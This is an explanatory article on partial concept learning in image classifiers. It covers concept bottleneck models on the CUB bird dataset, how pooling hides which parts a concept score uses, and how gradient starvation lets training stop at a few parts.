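# Partial concept learning in vision models: when a concept named for the whole object rests on only some of its parts

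## Concepts, parts and partial learning

Partial concept learning is a fault in image-recognition models in which the score for a property of a whole object depends on only one or two of its parts. For example, people read a score for "this bird is grey" as describing the whole bird, but the model may give a high score whenever the back is grey, whatever the colour of the belly. Such a model can still do well on a benchmark, because the colours of a real bird's parts tend to vary together and the back alone often gives the right answer. The fault matters when someone uses the score as an explanation, builds a rule on it or corrects it by hand.

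The topic belongs to interpretability research, which tries to describe in human terms what a model computes. Most of the evidence comes from photographs of birds, mainly because one bird dataset has labels for both properties and body parts.

### From an image to a class

An image classifier turns the pixels of a photograph into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. It computes the scores through many layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights. The earlier layers, together called the backbone, convert the picture into a grid of locations, each with a list of numbers that are the model's internal features. A pooling step then reduces the grid to a single list for the whole image, usually by taking the maximum or the mean over all locations, and a last layer multiplies that list by weights to get the category scores. Training adjusts the weights until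 the scores fit the labels of example images, without anyone specifying what any one feature should stand for.

A concept is a property that people can name, such as "grey" or "striped belly". A concept score is the number a model outputs to indicate how strongly a concept is present in an image. One way to get this score is to freeze a trained classifier and fit a linear probe to its internal features. The probe is a weighted sum of those features, with the weights chosen to predict the concept's label as well as possible.

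The other way is to build the concepts into the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which a network first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from them:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;g\;} (\hat c_1, \dots, \hat c_k) \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \hat y$$

Here $x$ is the image, $g$ computes $k$ concept scores, and $f$ computes the class $\hat y$ from those scores alone. This is a concept bottleneck model, or CBM. Each concept has its own unit in the middle layer, and the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes that unit's output as information about the concept's existence or strength. For a yes-or-no concept, the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the raw output $z$ into a probability. In the bird experiments, $f$ was a single linear layer, so each species' score was a weighted sum of concept scores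 and anyone could list the concepts that contributed most. A user could also overwrite a concept score and watch the class prediction change.

Training a CBM takes a label for every concept as well as for the class. In the joint version, training minimises

$$L_Y + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{C_j},$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error on the class, $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. (A sequential version fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to its outputs; an independent version fits $f$ to the true concept labels.) Each concept term compares one number with one label. No term concerns the place in the image where the evidence lay.

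On birds, Koh and colleagues' joint model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary classifier, getting 19.9% of test images wrong against 17.5%. Its concept scores failed to match 3.1% of the concept labels, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary classifier. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, call $g$ the concept extractor and $f$ the inference layer, and point out that only the inference layer is transparent. The extractor is as much a black box as any other neural network. Partial learning happens inside the extractor, so it can't be seen in the list of weighted concepts.

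A common variant loosens the bottleneck. In a concept embedding model (CEM), which *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced, the network computes two vectors for each concept $i$: $\hat c_i^+$ for when the concept is active and $\hat c_i^-$ for when it is not. It also computes a probability $\hat p_i$, and it passes on the mixture

$$\hat p_i\,\hat c_i^+ + (1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^-.$$

With $k$ concepts and vectors of length $m$, the class predictor receives $k \times m$ numbers instead of $k$. In a typical setting, with 112 concepts and vectors of length 16, it receives 1,792 numbers, while a person inspecting the model sees the 112 probabilities.

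### The bird dataset

Nearly everyone in this literature tests on CUB, the dataset introduced in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the image site Flickr and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label them. Its 312 yes-or-no attributes fall into 28 groups, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part. Belly colour, for example, has 15 attributes, one per colour.

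The workers also marked 15 parts in every image: back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, throat and tail, plus the left and right eye, leg and wing. Each part has a pixel location, called a keypoint, and a flag for whether it is visible. The keypoint is the median of five workers' clicks. It gives only the belly's position, so CUB cannot be used to measure how much of a bird the belly covers.

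The attribute labels have weaker support. Koh and colleagues note that each came from a single worker with no special knowledge of birds, and that one worker might label a belly red where another would choose "rufous", a reddish brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species, which gives every image of a species the same labels whatever the image shows, and kept only the attributes present in at least ten species after the vote. The remaining 112 attributes became the usual concept set for CBMs.

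Three of the 28 groups bear directly on partial learning. "Back colour" and "belly colour" are part concepts. Each describes one named region with its own keypoint, so a worker can answer by inspecting one spot. "Primary colour" is a whole-object concept, so the worker has to combine what is visible across the bird, and the word "primary" only partly indicates how.

### Three readings of "the bird is grey"

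A simplified bird makes the difficulty concrete. It has five parts (head, back, belly, wing and tail), each either grey or white, and a model has one detector for it, a concept score called "grey bird". The claim that the bird is grey could mean that some visible part is grey, that most visible parts are grey, or that every visible part is grey. Consider birds with a grey back and a white belly:

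| Bird | Some part | Most parts | Every visible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey head, back, wing and tail; white belly | grey | grey | not grey |
| Grey back and wing; white head, belly and tail | grey | not grey | not grey |
| The first bird from behind, belly out of sight | grey | grey | grey |

The first and third rows describe the same animal, so under the strictest reading its label depends on the camera angle. The middle reading is ambiguous, since "most" could mean most of the parts or most of the visible surface, and a wing covers far more of a bird than a head does. "Primary colour" in CUB presumably comes closest to "most of the visible surface", as judged at a glance by the labeller.

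A detector that responds only to the back makes errors under all three readings, though on different birds. Under "some part", it misses a bird whose only grey is on the belly. Under "most parts", it fails on the second row of the table, and under "every visible part", it fails on the first row as well. The reading also determines which behaviour counts as a fault in a single photograph. Under "some part", if the back is already grey, repainting the belly should not change the score. Anyone who tests a detector by altering one part therefore has to choose a reading first.

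Some whole-object concepts, such as size and outline, do not decompose in this way. A bird is large because of its overall size, not because most of its parts are large by some separate standard, and its outline depends on how the parts fit together. Rearranging the five parts in the picture would keep their colours but destroy the outline. Asking which parts a score covers therefore has no clear answer for size and outline, so the five-part bird is a model only for colour and pattern.

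Researchers disagree about which CUB attributes describe the whole bird. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, treat size, shape and primary colour as global descriptors that aren't anchored to any part. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, treats only the 19 size and shape attributes as global and routes each of the other 293, which must include primary colour, to a single body part. This is reasonable when the aim is to stop a throat-colour score from depending on the wing, but it ties a claim about the whole bird to the summary vector of one part.

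### Partial coverage and the failures next to it

Write the detector's output as a function of the five part colours and of everything else in the picture:

$$s(\text{head}, \text{back}, \text{belly}, \text{wing}, \text{tail}, \text{rest}).$$

Partial coverage means that $s$ depends on some of the parts relevant to a whole-object concept and ignores the others. Strictly, $s$ ignores the belly if changing it from grey to white never changes the score, whatever the other parts look like, even on birds where the belly determines whether the concept applies. In real networks a part's influence is seldom exactly zero, so in practice the claim is that the belly has far too little influence on $s$ given how much the concept depends on it.

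Part substitution differs from partial learning in that the score for a concept about one part, such as "the belly is grey", depends on another part, such as the head. A "grey bird" detector that relies only on the back uses legitimate evidence but too little of it, while a "grey belly" detector driven by the head uses evidence from a part that the concept's name does not mention. Forcing every part concept to depend on its own region would fix substitution but could leave "grey bird" as partial as before.

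Most of the published measurements concern substitution. Saralajew and colleagues found scores for body, wing and tail concepts that depended largely on the head. Their localisation test checks whether a score peaks near the keypoint for its part, so they left out size, shape and primary colour, which have no keypoint. The exclusion is sensible for that kind of test, but the results do not directly measure primary colour, CUB's own whole-object colour concept.

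A third problem is that the score may depend on the background, such as the sky, the water or the branch. Koh and colleagues tested for this by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new scene. Each species always appeared against one type of place in training, and they shuffled the pairings for the test. An ordinary classifier got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the joint CBM got 48.2% wrong. They attribute the CBM's advantage to many species sharing each concept, so that a concept appears against many backgrounds in training and is less tied to any of them. This is decent evidence that concepts can weaken a spurious link to the background, at least in a toy setting. The test doesn't measure how much of the bird a concept covers, because a detector that responds only to the bird's back could still pass it perfectly.

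### Information in the network and information in the score

It is tempting to answer a charge of partial coverage by showing that the network "knows" the colour of the belly. A linear probe can seem to show exactly that. The trouble is that a fact can be present in the internal features without affecting the concept score. Suppose that the features contain just two numbers, $h_{\text{back}}$ and $h_{\text{belly}}$, each recording how grey that part is, and that the detector computes

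$$s = 1 \cdot h_{\text{back}} + 0 \cdot h_{\text{belly}}.$$

A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ recovers the belly's greyness without error, even though the "grey bird" score does not depend on it. Showing that the network represents the belly's colour therefore does not show that the concept score uses it, and only the latter would count against partial coverage.

Koh and colleagues make a similar point about probes in general. They argue that accurate probing is necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a trained model through concepts, because a readable concept need not affect the model's prediction. An accurate probe does not always show that the model represents the concept itself, either. Because grey-bellied species have characteristic heads, a probe for belly colour may succeed using head features alone.

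A CEM's internal vectors can hold information that is missing from its concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the species from the scores and another to predict it from the vectors. With one set of concept labels per species, the probe on the scores reached 69.7% accuracy and the probe on the vectors 75.0%, close to the model's own 76.9%. With labels made separately for each image, the probes reached 52.2% and 68.6%. The experiment does not demonstrate partial coverage, because the probes predicted species and not the colour of any part. It does show that inspecting the internal vectors is no substitute for inspecting the scores.

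### Names for the problem

The literature has no settled name for a whole-object concept that rests on too few parts. Most related terms concern evidence from the wrong place. "Locality" usually means that a score depends only on the region its concept refers to, and "grounding" means that it depends on the visual evidence a person would recognise as the concept. Ramachandram describes a "spatial grounding gap", as when a throat-colour score draws on a patch of wing. Saralajew and colleagues call the substitution they observed head-proxy behaviour and class such errors as shortcut learning, the general term for models succeeding through unintended cues. Researchers who train networks to locate objects from image labels alone complain that the networks rely on the most discriminative part, which is closer to partial coverage. Margeloiu (2021) raised an early and much broader problem in *Do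 Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reporting that CBM concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image.

Debole and colleagues distinguish several other defects that even an accurate concept score can have. A leaky score carries information that helps predict the class but does not belong to the concept. Entangled scores carry information about one another, and impure scores have correlations that the true concepts lack. In all three cases the scores contain extra information, whereas a score with partial coverage is missing some. One detector can have both problems. For example, a "grey bird" score that depends only on the back is in effect a second "grey back" score.

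## How an image-level score hides missing parts

The image-level score for "grey bird" is a single number pooled across locations, so it doesn't show which locations contributed to it. Two detectors can give the same photograph the same score even though one responds to the whole bird and the other only to its back.

### Maximum and mean pooling

Take the five-part bird again, and let $r_1, \dots, r_5$ be a detector's responses at the back, head, belly, wing and tail. A higher response means stronger evidence of grey. The two usual ways to pool $n$ responses are

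$$s_{\max} = \max(r_1,\dots,r_n), \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,$$

and the detector reports "grey" when the pooled score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Three invented sets of responses illustrate what gets lost:

| Responses (back, head, belly, wing, tail) | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (4, 4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

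A bird with a strong response only at the back has the same mean score as a bird with a weak response everywhere, and the same maximum score as a bird with a strong response everywhere. With a threshold of 0.5, all three birds count as grey whether the image is scored by the mean or the maximum.

The zeros in (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) could arise because the bird is grey only on its back, or because the bird is grey all over and the detector responds only to backs. The pooled score is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether the detector's coverage is partial.

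The formula also limits which reading of "the bird is grey" the detector can express, often without anyone having chosen one. A maximum over parts followed by a threshold means "some part is grey enough". "Every part is grey" would need the minimum, which is 0 for the first set of responses and 0.8 for the second. This reading also requires some way to locate the visible parts first, because a patch of branch or sky would nearly always lower the minimum over a whole photograph and make it useless. The mean measures the total amount of response, which matches none of the three readings exactly, because a very strong response in one place can make up for no response elsewhere.

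Formulas between the maximum and the mean have the same weakness. In *Seed, Expand and Constrain*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) proposed sorting the responses from highest to lowest, weighting the $j$-th by $d^{\,j-1}$ and dividing by the sum of the weights. A $d$ of 0 gives the maximum and a $d$ of 1 gives the mean. With $d=0.5$, the back-only responses score about 2.06 and the even ones 0.8. The weights for five parts add up to at most 5, so the back-only bird scores at least $4/5 = 0.8$ for any $d$ from 0 to 1.

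### Pooling over locations in real networks

A real network pools over the cells of a grid, and the formulas don't identify which cells belong to the belly. Under mean pooling, a part's influence therefore grows with its visible area, and background cells count too. On a 14 by 14 grid, a belly that fills ten cells supplies about 5% of the mean if all cells respond equally, so a detector could fail to respond to the belly and still score almost as high.

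Concept bottleneck models use both formulas. In the model that Saralajew and colleagues built for their audit, the score is the maximum over locations of a cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how well the features at a location align with a learned vector for the concept. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) instead describes an architecture that averages the features over all locations and then applies a linear layer. The order makes no difference to the result, because

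$$\sum_k w_k\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_u f_k(u)\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(u)\Big),$$

where $f_k(u)$ is feature $k$ at location $u$ and $w_k$ is its weight for the concept. Apart from any constant offset, the score is exactly the mean of a map of local responses, so the five-part arithmetic carries over.

A ceiling on the responses can force every part to respond if the parts are weighted equally. With five parts and a ceiling of 1, the mean cannot exceed 0.8 if one part doesn't respond, so a threshold of 0.9 requires all five. But in a linear layer the weights can grow, so a single part can still produce a high score. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) reports Bae, Noh and Kim's observation that a feature active over a small area gets a small average even when its peak is high, and that training often compensates by giving it a larger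 weight. A small grey patch can then contribute as much to the score as a large one.

The arithmetic assumes that each response depends only on its own part, which is often false. In Kolesnikov and Lampert's network, each location's output could depend on a region 378 pixels wide, while the input image was only 321 pixels wide. The location with the highest response may therefore combine evidence from the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues prevented this in some of their models by limiting each location to a small patch. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, 90.4% of the concept predictions matched the species-level labels, and with patches of 9 by 9 pixels the figure fell to 76.2%. They attribute the fall to small patches being unable to cover shapes, patterns and colours that span several parts. We would expect this if a maximum over tiny patches can find the greyest patch but can't combine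 several.

Many vision transformers, a newer family of backbones, collect information from all patches into one summary vector, the class token. A concept score computed from that vector has no simple formula in terms of parts. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes a fault called lazy aggregation, in which the class token draws on background patches, and proposes averaging only selected, more stable patches to tie the token to the foreground. Without such a correction, the score is not a sum over the bird's parts.

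### Why test accuracy cannot settle the matter

If the score hides the missing parts, perhaps the mistakes reveal them. Whether they do depends on the birds in the test set. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 40% of the birds are grey all over, 50% have no grey and 10% have a grey back and a white belly. The label is "every part is grey", and two detectors each read a single part perfectly:

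| Birds | Share | Correct answer | Back detector | Belly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey all over | 40% | grey | grey | grey |
| No grey | 50% | not grey | not grey | not grey |
| Grey back, white belly | 10% | not grey | grey | not grey |

The back detector scores 90% but gets every mixed bird wrong. A detector that used all five parts but made mistakes on a random 10% of photographs would also score 90%, but it would get nine in ten mixed birds right.

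The belly detector is more worrying because it scores 100% while ignoring the other four parts (back, head, wing and tail). The test set contains no bird that would reveal this, such as one with a grey belly and a white back.

The general bound takes only a few lines. Let $c_1,\dots,c_n$ be the true colours of the parts, each grey or not, and let the correct label be grey when all parts are grey and not grey when none is. All three readings of "the bird is grey" meet this condition, and they differ only on mixed birds. Now let a detector report the colour of part $j$ without error. Whenever the parts agree, $c_j$ equals the label, so the detector can be wrong only when they disagree:

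$$P(\text{error}) \le P(\text{parts disagree}) = \delta .$$

If the detector misreads the part it relies on in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of images, and that part isn't visible in a fraction $h$, the bound becomes $\delta + \varepsilon + h$. When all three terms are small, the detector is guaranteed high accuracy on the test set, however many other parts it ignores.

Comparing two readings of the label makes the bound more exact. The detector errs on the mixed birds whose part $j$ is grey if the label means "every part is grey", and on the other mixed birds if it means "some part is grey", so the two error rates add up to $\delta$. In the example, the back detector has 10% error on "every part" and none on "some part", and the belly detector has the reverse. A one-part detector can therefore show no error just because the labellers used the reading that suits its part.

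Labels can also hide the mixed birds. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the usual CUB labels are set by majority vote, which removes differences between sexes and plumages. If most members of a species are grey all over, a white-bellied individual is still labelled "grey", and a detector that responds only to the back is scored as correct. They conclude that species accuracy on CUB is "underdetermined" as evidence of reasoning through concepts, because several different mechanisms can produce the same number. The arithmetic above is a reason to be equally suspicious of the accuracy of a single concept.

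### Does mean pooling find the whole object?

Researchers who wanted networks to locate objects without location labels had to choose between mean and maximum pooling. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) argued that mean pooling encourages a network to identify an object's full extent, whereas maximum pooling encourages it to identify one discriminative part. Every low response lowers the mean, so a network can raise its score by responding to all the discriminative parts, while the maximum depends only on the highest response.

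The five-part example only partly supports this. Starting from (4, 0, 0, 0, 0), raising the belly's response to 4 doubles the mean from 0.8 to 1.6 and leaves the maximum at 4. But raising the back's response from 4 to 8 also doubles the mean. The mean increases with the response of any part, so it favours a wider spread only once the strongest part has reached some ceiling. The argument also applies only to *discriminative* parts. If the belly doesn't help separate the categories, neither formula trains the network to respond to it, so the parts that training favours depend on the data as much as on the pooling.

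Zhou and colleagues tested the claim by training GoogLeNet with each formula on the 1,000 object categories of the ImageNet challenge. They drew a box around the strongest region of the network's response map and counted an error if the top predicted category was wrong or the box overlapped the true one too little.

| Pooling | Category error | Category or box error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 35.0% | 56.40% |
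| Maximum | 35.6% | 57.78% |

Mean pooling was 1.4 percentage points better at finding the object, but it was also 0.6 points better at naming it. The direction fits the argument, but the effect is small. Both networks named the object correctly far more often than they got both the name and the box right. On CUB, a classifier using the mean-pooled network's features identified the species correctly in 63.0% of images, while the boxes matched the bird adequately in only 41.0%. The remaining 59.0% doesn't measure missing parts, because a bad box can be too large as well as too small.

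*Hide-and-Seek* (2018) found a larger effect of pooling than earlier work had, but hiding parts of the training images reversed it. Singh, Yu and colleagues used AlexNet, an older network, and measured how often the box was right when the true category was given. Mean pooling reached 54.90% and maximum pooling 50.40%. They then hid random patches of each training image, so that the most telling part was often missing, and maximum pooling reached 59.27% and mean pooling 58.43%. Their example pictures also show a mean-pooled network, trained on full images, highlighting only the faces of animals, although mean pooling was supposed to discourage this.

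Rossetti, Zappia and colleagues (2022) give a stronger counterexample in *Max Pooling with Vision Transformers reconciles class and shape*. They trained a transformer with maximum pooling over patches, using only image-level labels, and derived object masks from the patch scores. The overlap between predicted and true masks, divided by their combined area and averaged over categories, was 67.7% on the training images of the PASCAL VOC 2012 benchmark, higher than for any earlier method they compared. The masks covered much of the objects even though a single patch determines each category's pooled score. This is partly because the same weights score every patch, so when training raises one patch's score, it also raises the scores of patches with similar features. That might help with a concept like "grey", since a grey belly probably produces features much like those of a grey back. Their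 network also mixes information between neighbouring patches and trains on shifted and rescaled copies of each image, so the result can't be attributed to maximum pooling alone.

Kolesnikov and Lampert report that networks trained with mean pooling tend to overestimate the size of objects, while those trained with max pooling underestimate it. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) attributes this to how the training signal flows back through the pooling step. Max pooling sends the whole signal to one location, while mean pooling divides it equally among all locations, so the response may spread over the whole object and onto background that is nearby or usually appears with it. A "grey bird" detector, for example, could also respond to grey water.

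All these experiments use object categories such as "dog" and measure the area of a map, box or mask. They are relevant to partial coverage by analogy, because a map that covers only a dog's face is like a colour score that depends only on the back. On this evidence, mean pooling makes wide coverage somewhat more likely but does not come close to guaranteeing it.

### When one part is good enough

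Reading only some of the parts arguably doesn't matter if the parts of real objects nearly always agree. If $\delta$ is 0.1%, a perfect back detector errs on at most one bird in a thousand, and few datasets are labelled accurately enough to reveal so small an error rate. Reading more parts could even make the detector worse, because each extra response adds noise.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, scored every image patch for concepts inside Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that processes both images and text, then pooled the patch scores to decide whether each concept was present. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, taking the maximum gave an F1 score of 0.83, and taking the mean gave 0.67. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) For most concepts, detection worked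 best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of responses from inside the concept's own region passed. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the responses from inside that region were higher than nearly all responses from images without the concept, so most patches that showed the concept added little except noise.

These questions were about presence, such as whether there is a person anywhere in the image. One patch can be enough to establish that, so a maximum is the right formula. Whether "the bird's primary colour is grey" is true depends on how much of the bird is grey, which a single high-scoring patch doesn't establish. In a transformer, one patch's features can also hold information from the rest of the image, so relying on few patches doesn't necessarily mean relying on few parts.

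The objection also assumes that the bird's back is visible in every photo. When the back is hidden, a back detector has no evidence to use, although a grey head and belly may be in plain view. Hidden parts are common in CUB, and Saralajew and colleagues found that wing and tail attributes were out of view especially often. A detector that could use whichever parts were visible would not have this weakness.

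Mixed-colour objects are a harder problem because a one-part detector's errors are concentrated on them. In a place where half the birds had grey backs and white bellies, the same back detector from the 40–50–10 example would be 50% accurate on "every part is grey", down from 90%. A single animal with unusual plumage poses the same problem. Kolesnikov and Lampert describe a similar problem in a different task, where methods often fail to cover the whole of a person wearing clothes of different colours.

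So the objection holds for someone who needs only the label, for objects like those in the test set, seen from similar angles. But it doesn't justify reading the score as a description of the individual bird in the photograph, because that description matters most when the bird's parts differ. The informative measure would be accuracy on these mixed birds alone. CUB labels back colour and belly colour separately, so a researcher could pick out such birds without altering any images, although the selection would be rough because each label rests on one worker's judgement.

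## Why training can stop at a few parts

A detector's weights change during training only in response to its remaining errors. If the detector can classify nearly every training image correctly from the back alone, it has little error left from which to learn about the belly. This effect follows from the loss function and appears even in a detector with two weights.

### How the learning signal fades

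Let a "grey bird" detector compute

$$s = w_{\text{back}} h_{\text{back}} + w_{\text{belly}} h_{\text{belly}},$$

where each feature $h$ is positive for a grey part and negative for a white one. The label $y$ is +1 for a grey bird and −1 for any other. The margin $m = ys$ is positive when the detector is right, and it grows with the detector's confidence. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$. On a single image, gradient descent changes the belly's weight in proportion to

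$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{belly}}} = \sigma(-m)\, y\, h_{\text{belly}}, \qquad \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ depends on the total margin, regardless of which part produced it. At the start of training, $m$ is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once the back alone gives $m = 5$, the factor is about 0.0067, so the detector learns the belly about 75 times more slowly than at the start, even though the belly's colour is as informative as before. At $m = 10$, it learns the belly about 11,000 times more slowly.

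The same factor slows learning about the back, so the belly falls behind only if the back starts with an advantage. Suppose each training bird is a single colour, the weights start at zero, and the back's feature is three times the size of the belly's. The two weights then keep a ratio of 3 to 1, and the back supplies 90% of the score throughout training. In a network with more layers, an early lead tends to grow. The gradient for a weight in one layer is multiplied by the later layers' weights, so a feature with large weights along its path gains faster than one with small weights.

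Mixed birds help keep the training signal for the belly from fading. A bird with a grey back and a white belly, for example, is labelled "not grey" because "grey" requires every part to be grey. A detector that relies on the back has a margin of −5 on this bird, and the factor is 0.993. If 1% of the training birds are like this and the two parts' features are the same size, these birds contribute more to the belly's weight (0.01 × 0.993 ≈ 0.0099) than the other 99% do (0.99 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.0066). So the signal for the belly fades almost completely only when mixed birds are very rare or mislabelled.

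### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a network with one hidden layer and a class whose images all contain one feature, while only a fraction $p$ of them also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops once the network's confidence on every image of the class reaches $1-\delta$. They proved that its confidence on an image with only the second feature is then at most

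$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{p}}.$$

If training stops at 99.99% confidence, the bound is 99% when the second feature is present in half the images, 72% when it is in a tenth, and 52% when it is in a hundredth. For a bird detector, if every photograph shows the back, $p$ would be the share that also show the belly.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that the network cannot classify images that contain only the rare feature. That is too strong, because 72% is still above 50%. In their proof, the weight on the rare feature also grows throughout training, so the theorem describes a part that has some influence, but too little. The theorem also depends on the strong assumptions that the classes are linearly separable, that each hidden neuron responds to only one class from the start, and that the common feature begins with a lead.

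The analysis also covers the hinge loss, which some classifiers use instead of the logistic loss. Its gradient stays at full strength until the margin reaches 1, then drops to zero. By the same reasoning as for the logistic loss, if a feature for the back reached this margin first, there would be no training signal at all for the belly.

In one experiment, researchers brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained an ordinary deep network on them. The network classified altered test images perfectly but got only 43.2% of the unaltered ones right. It clearly relied on brightness. It might also have learned whiskers and outlines, but too weakly to outweigh brightness. Because brightness is not a part of a cat, this failure is closer to reliance on the background than to learning only some of a cat's parts.

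*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making one feature stronger leaves the trained network with a weaker response to the other. The accompanying theorem proves this for two classes and two features of unequal strength that occur in the same images. It treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is an approximation for very wide networks.

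The two-weight detector has the same property if the loss includes weight decay, a penalty $\frac{\kappa}{2}(w_{\text{back}}^2 + w_{\text{belly}}^2)$ that keeps the weights small. Let the features have sizes $a$ for the back and $b$ for the belly. Setting the gradient to zero shows that the belly contributes $b^2\sigma(-m)/\kappa$ to the final margin. A stronger back raises $m$, which lowers $\sigma(-m)$ and with it the belly's contribution. With $\kappa = 0.01$ the numbers are:

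| Size of back feature | Size of belly feature | Back's contribution | Belly's contribution | Score for grey back, white belly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.72 | 0.52 | 4.20 |

The belly's feature is identical in both rows, but in the second row the detector classifies the mixed bird as grey with high confidence. These are the weights at the end of training, so further training would not change them.

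*Gradient Starvation* describes a small experiment in which a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved clouds of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift, just enough for a straight line to separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor a different optimiser or network architecture changed this.

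A larger test used celebrity portraits, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, its worst group. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights, so the margin can't grow as far and the gradient fades less. With two settings tuned separately for each class, it raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. The unintended cue here was gender, not a missing body part, but the errors fall on the combination that was rare in training, as a back detector's errors fall on mixed birds.

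A network trained with spectral decoupling can still keep the first feature it learns. In a test with coloured digits, colour predicted the label in training but usually matched the wrong label in testing. An ordinary network got 23.9% right, and one trained with spectral decoupling got 67.2%. On coloured images with no digit, both got 9.4% right, so both had learned the colour. The network trained with spectral decoupling had apparently learned the digits' shapes as well. A "grey bird" detector needs the same kind of change, so that it learns the belly and still uses the back.

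*Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that starvation can also be harmless. If the dominant feature is equally reliable in training and testing, ignoring weaker features may keep the network from fitting noise.

### Two equally good features

In the starvation results, the model favours the stronger or more common feature. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied classes with several features that are about equally useful in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. For example, a car can be recognised by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs of cars show all three, but one taken from the front may show no wheels.

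The simplest version of their model has two classes with two features each. In each class, 80% of the images contain both of the class's features, 10% contain only the first and 10% contain only the second. They call images with both features multi-view and images with only one single-view. The share of single-view images, $\mu$, is 0.2 here. Each image also contains a faint trace of a feature from the other class, as when a headlight resembles a cat's eye.

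In the first phase of training on this data, the network learns one feature for each class, such as headlights for cars. This is enough to classify all the multi-view images and half of the single-view ones, 90% in total. As the margins on these images grow, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks and their gradients almost vanish. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network about wheels, so in the second phase it memorises them by the random noise in each image. The network therefore reaches 100% accuracy on the training set without learning both features, but only 90% on new images, where the memorised noise doesn't help.

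Random initialisation largely determines which feature a network comes to rely on. Before training, a filter has small random weights and so responds slightly more to one feature than to the other. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed activation function that is proportional to $z^4$ for a small response $z$, which makes its gradient proportional to $z^3$. If a filter responds twice as strongly to headlights as to wheels, its headlight response receives eight times the gradient. The difference grows quickly, and the headlights produce a large margin before the wheels have had much effect. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the network can end up relying on either feature, even if one is consistently stronger in the data. So two networks could learn from the same photographs, reach the same accuracy and rely on different parts.

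The full theorems concern a two-layer convolutional network and a very large number of classes $k$. Each class has two features, and all the features are at right angles to one another. Each feature occupies a few of an image's $k^2$ patches, and the other patches contain mostly noise. Single-view images must be a small fraction $\mu$ of the training set, which contains about $k^{1.2}/\mu$ images. With 100 classes, about 250 images would be single-view, or two or three per class, leaving few examples for the second feature.

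The theory also compares three ways of adding the missing features. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that differ only in their random initialisation. Distillation trains a new network to match the outputs of an existing model, usually along with the true labels. In self-distillation, the existing model is a single network of the same design as the new one.

| Model | Error on new images |
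|---|---|
| One network | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ |
| Ensemble | at most 0.01μ |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | at most 0.01μ |
| One network after self-distillation | at most 0.26μ |

(The formal theorems state a tighter bound of 0.001μ for the ensemble and the network distilled from it.)

The figures follow from simple counting. One network learns one of the two features of each class, so it fails on half the single-view images. Two independent networks learn the same feature for about half the classes and different features for the rest. Together they fail only on half the single-view images in the classes where they learned the same feature, which gives an error of 0.25μ. Each additional network halves the error, so ten networks would have an error of about 0.001μ.

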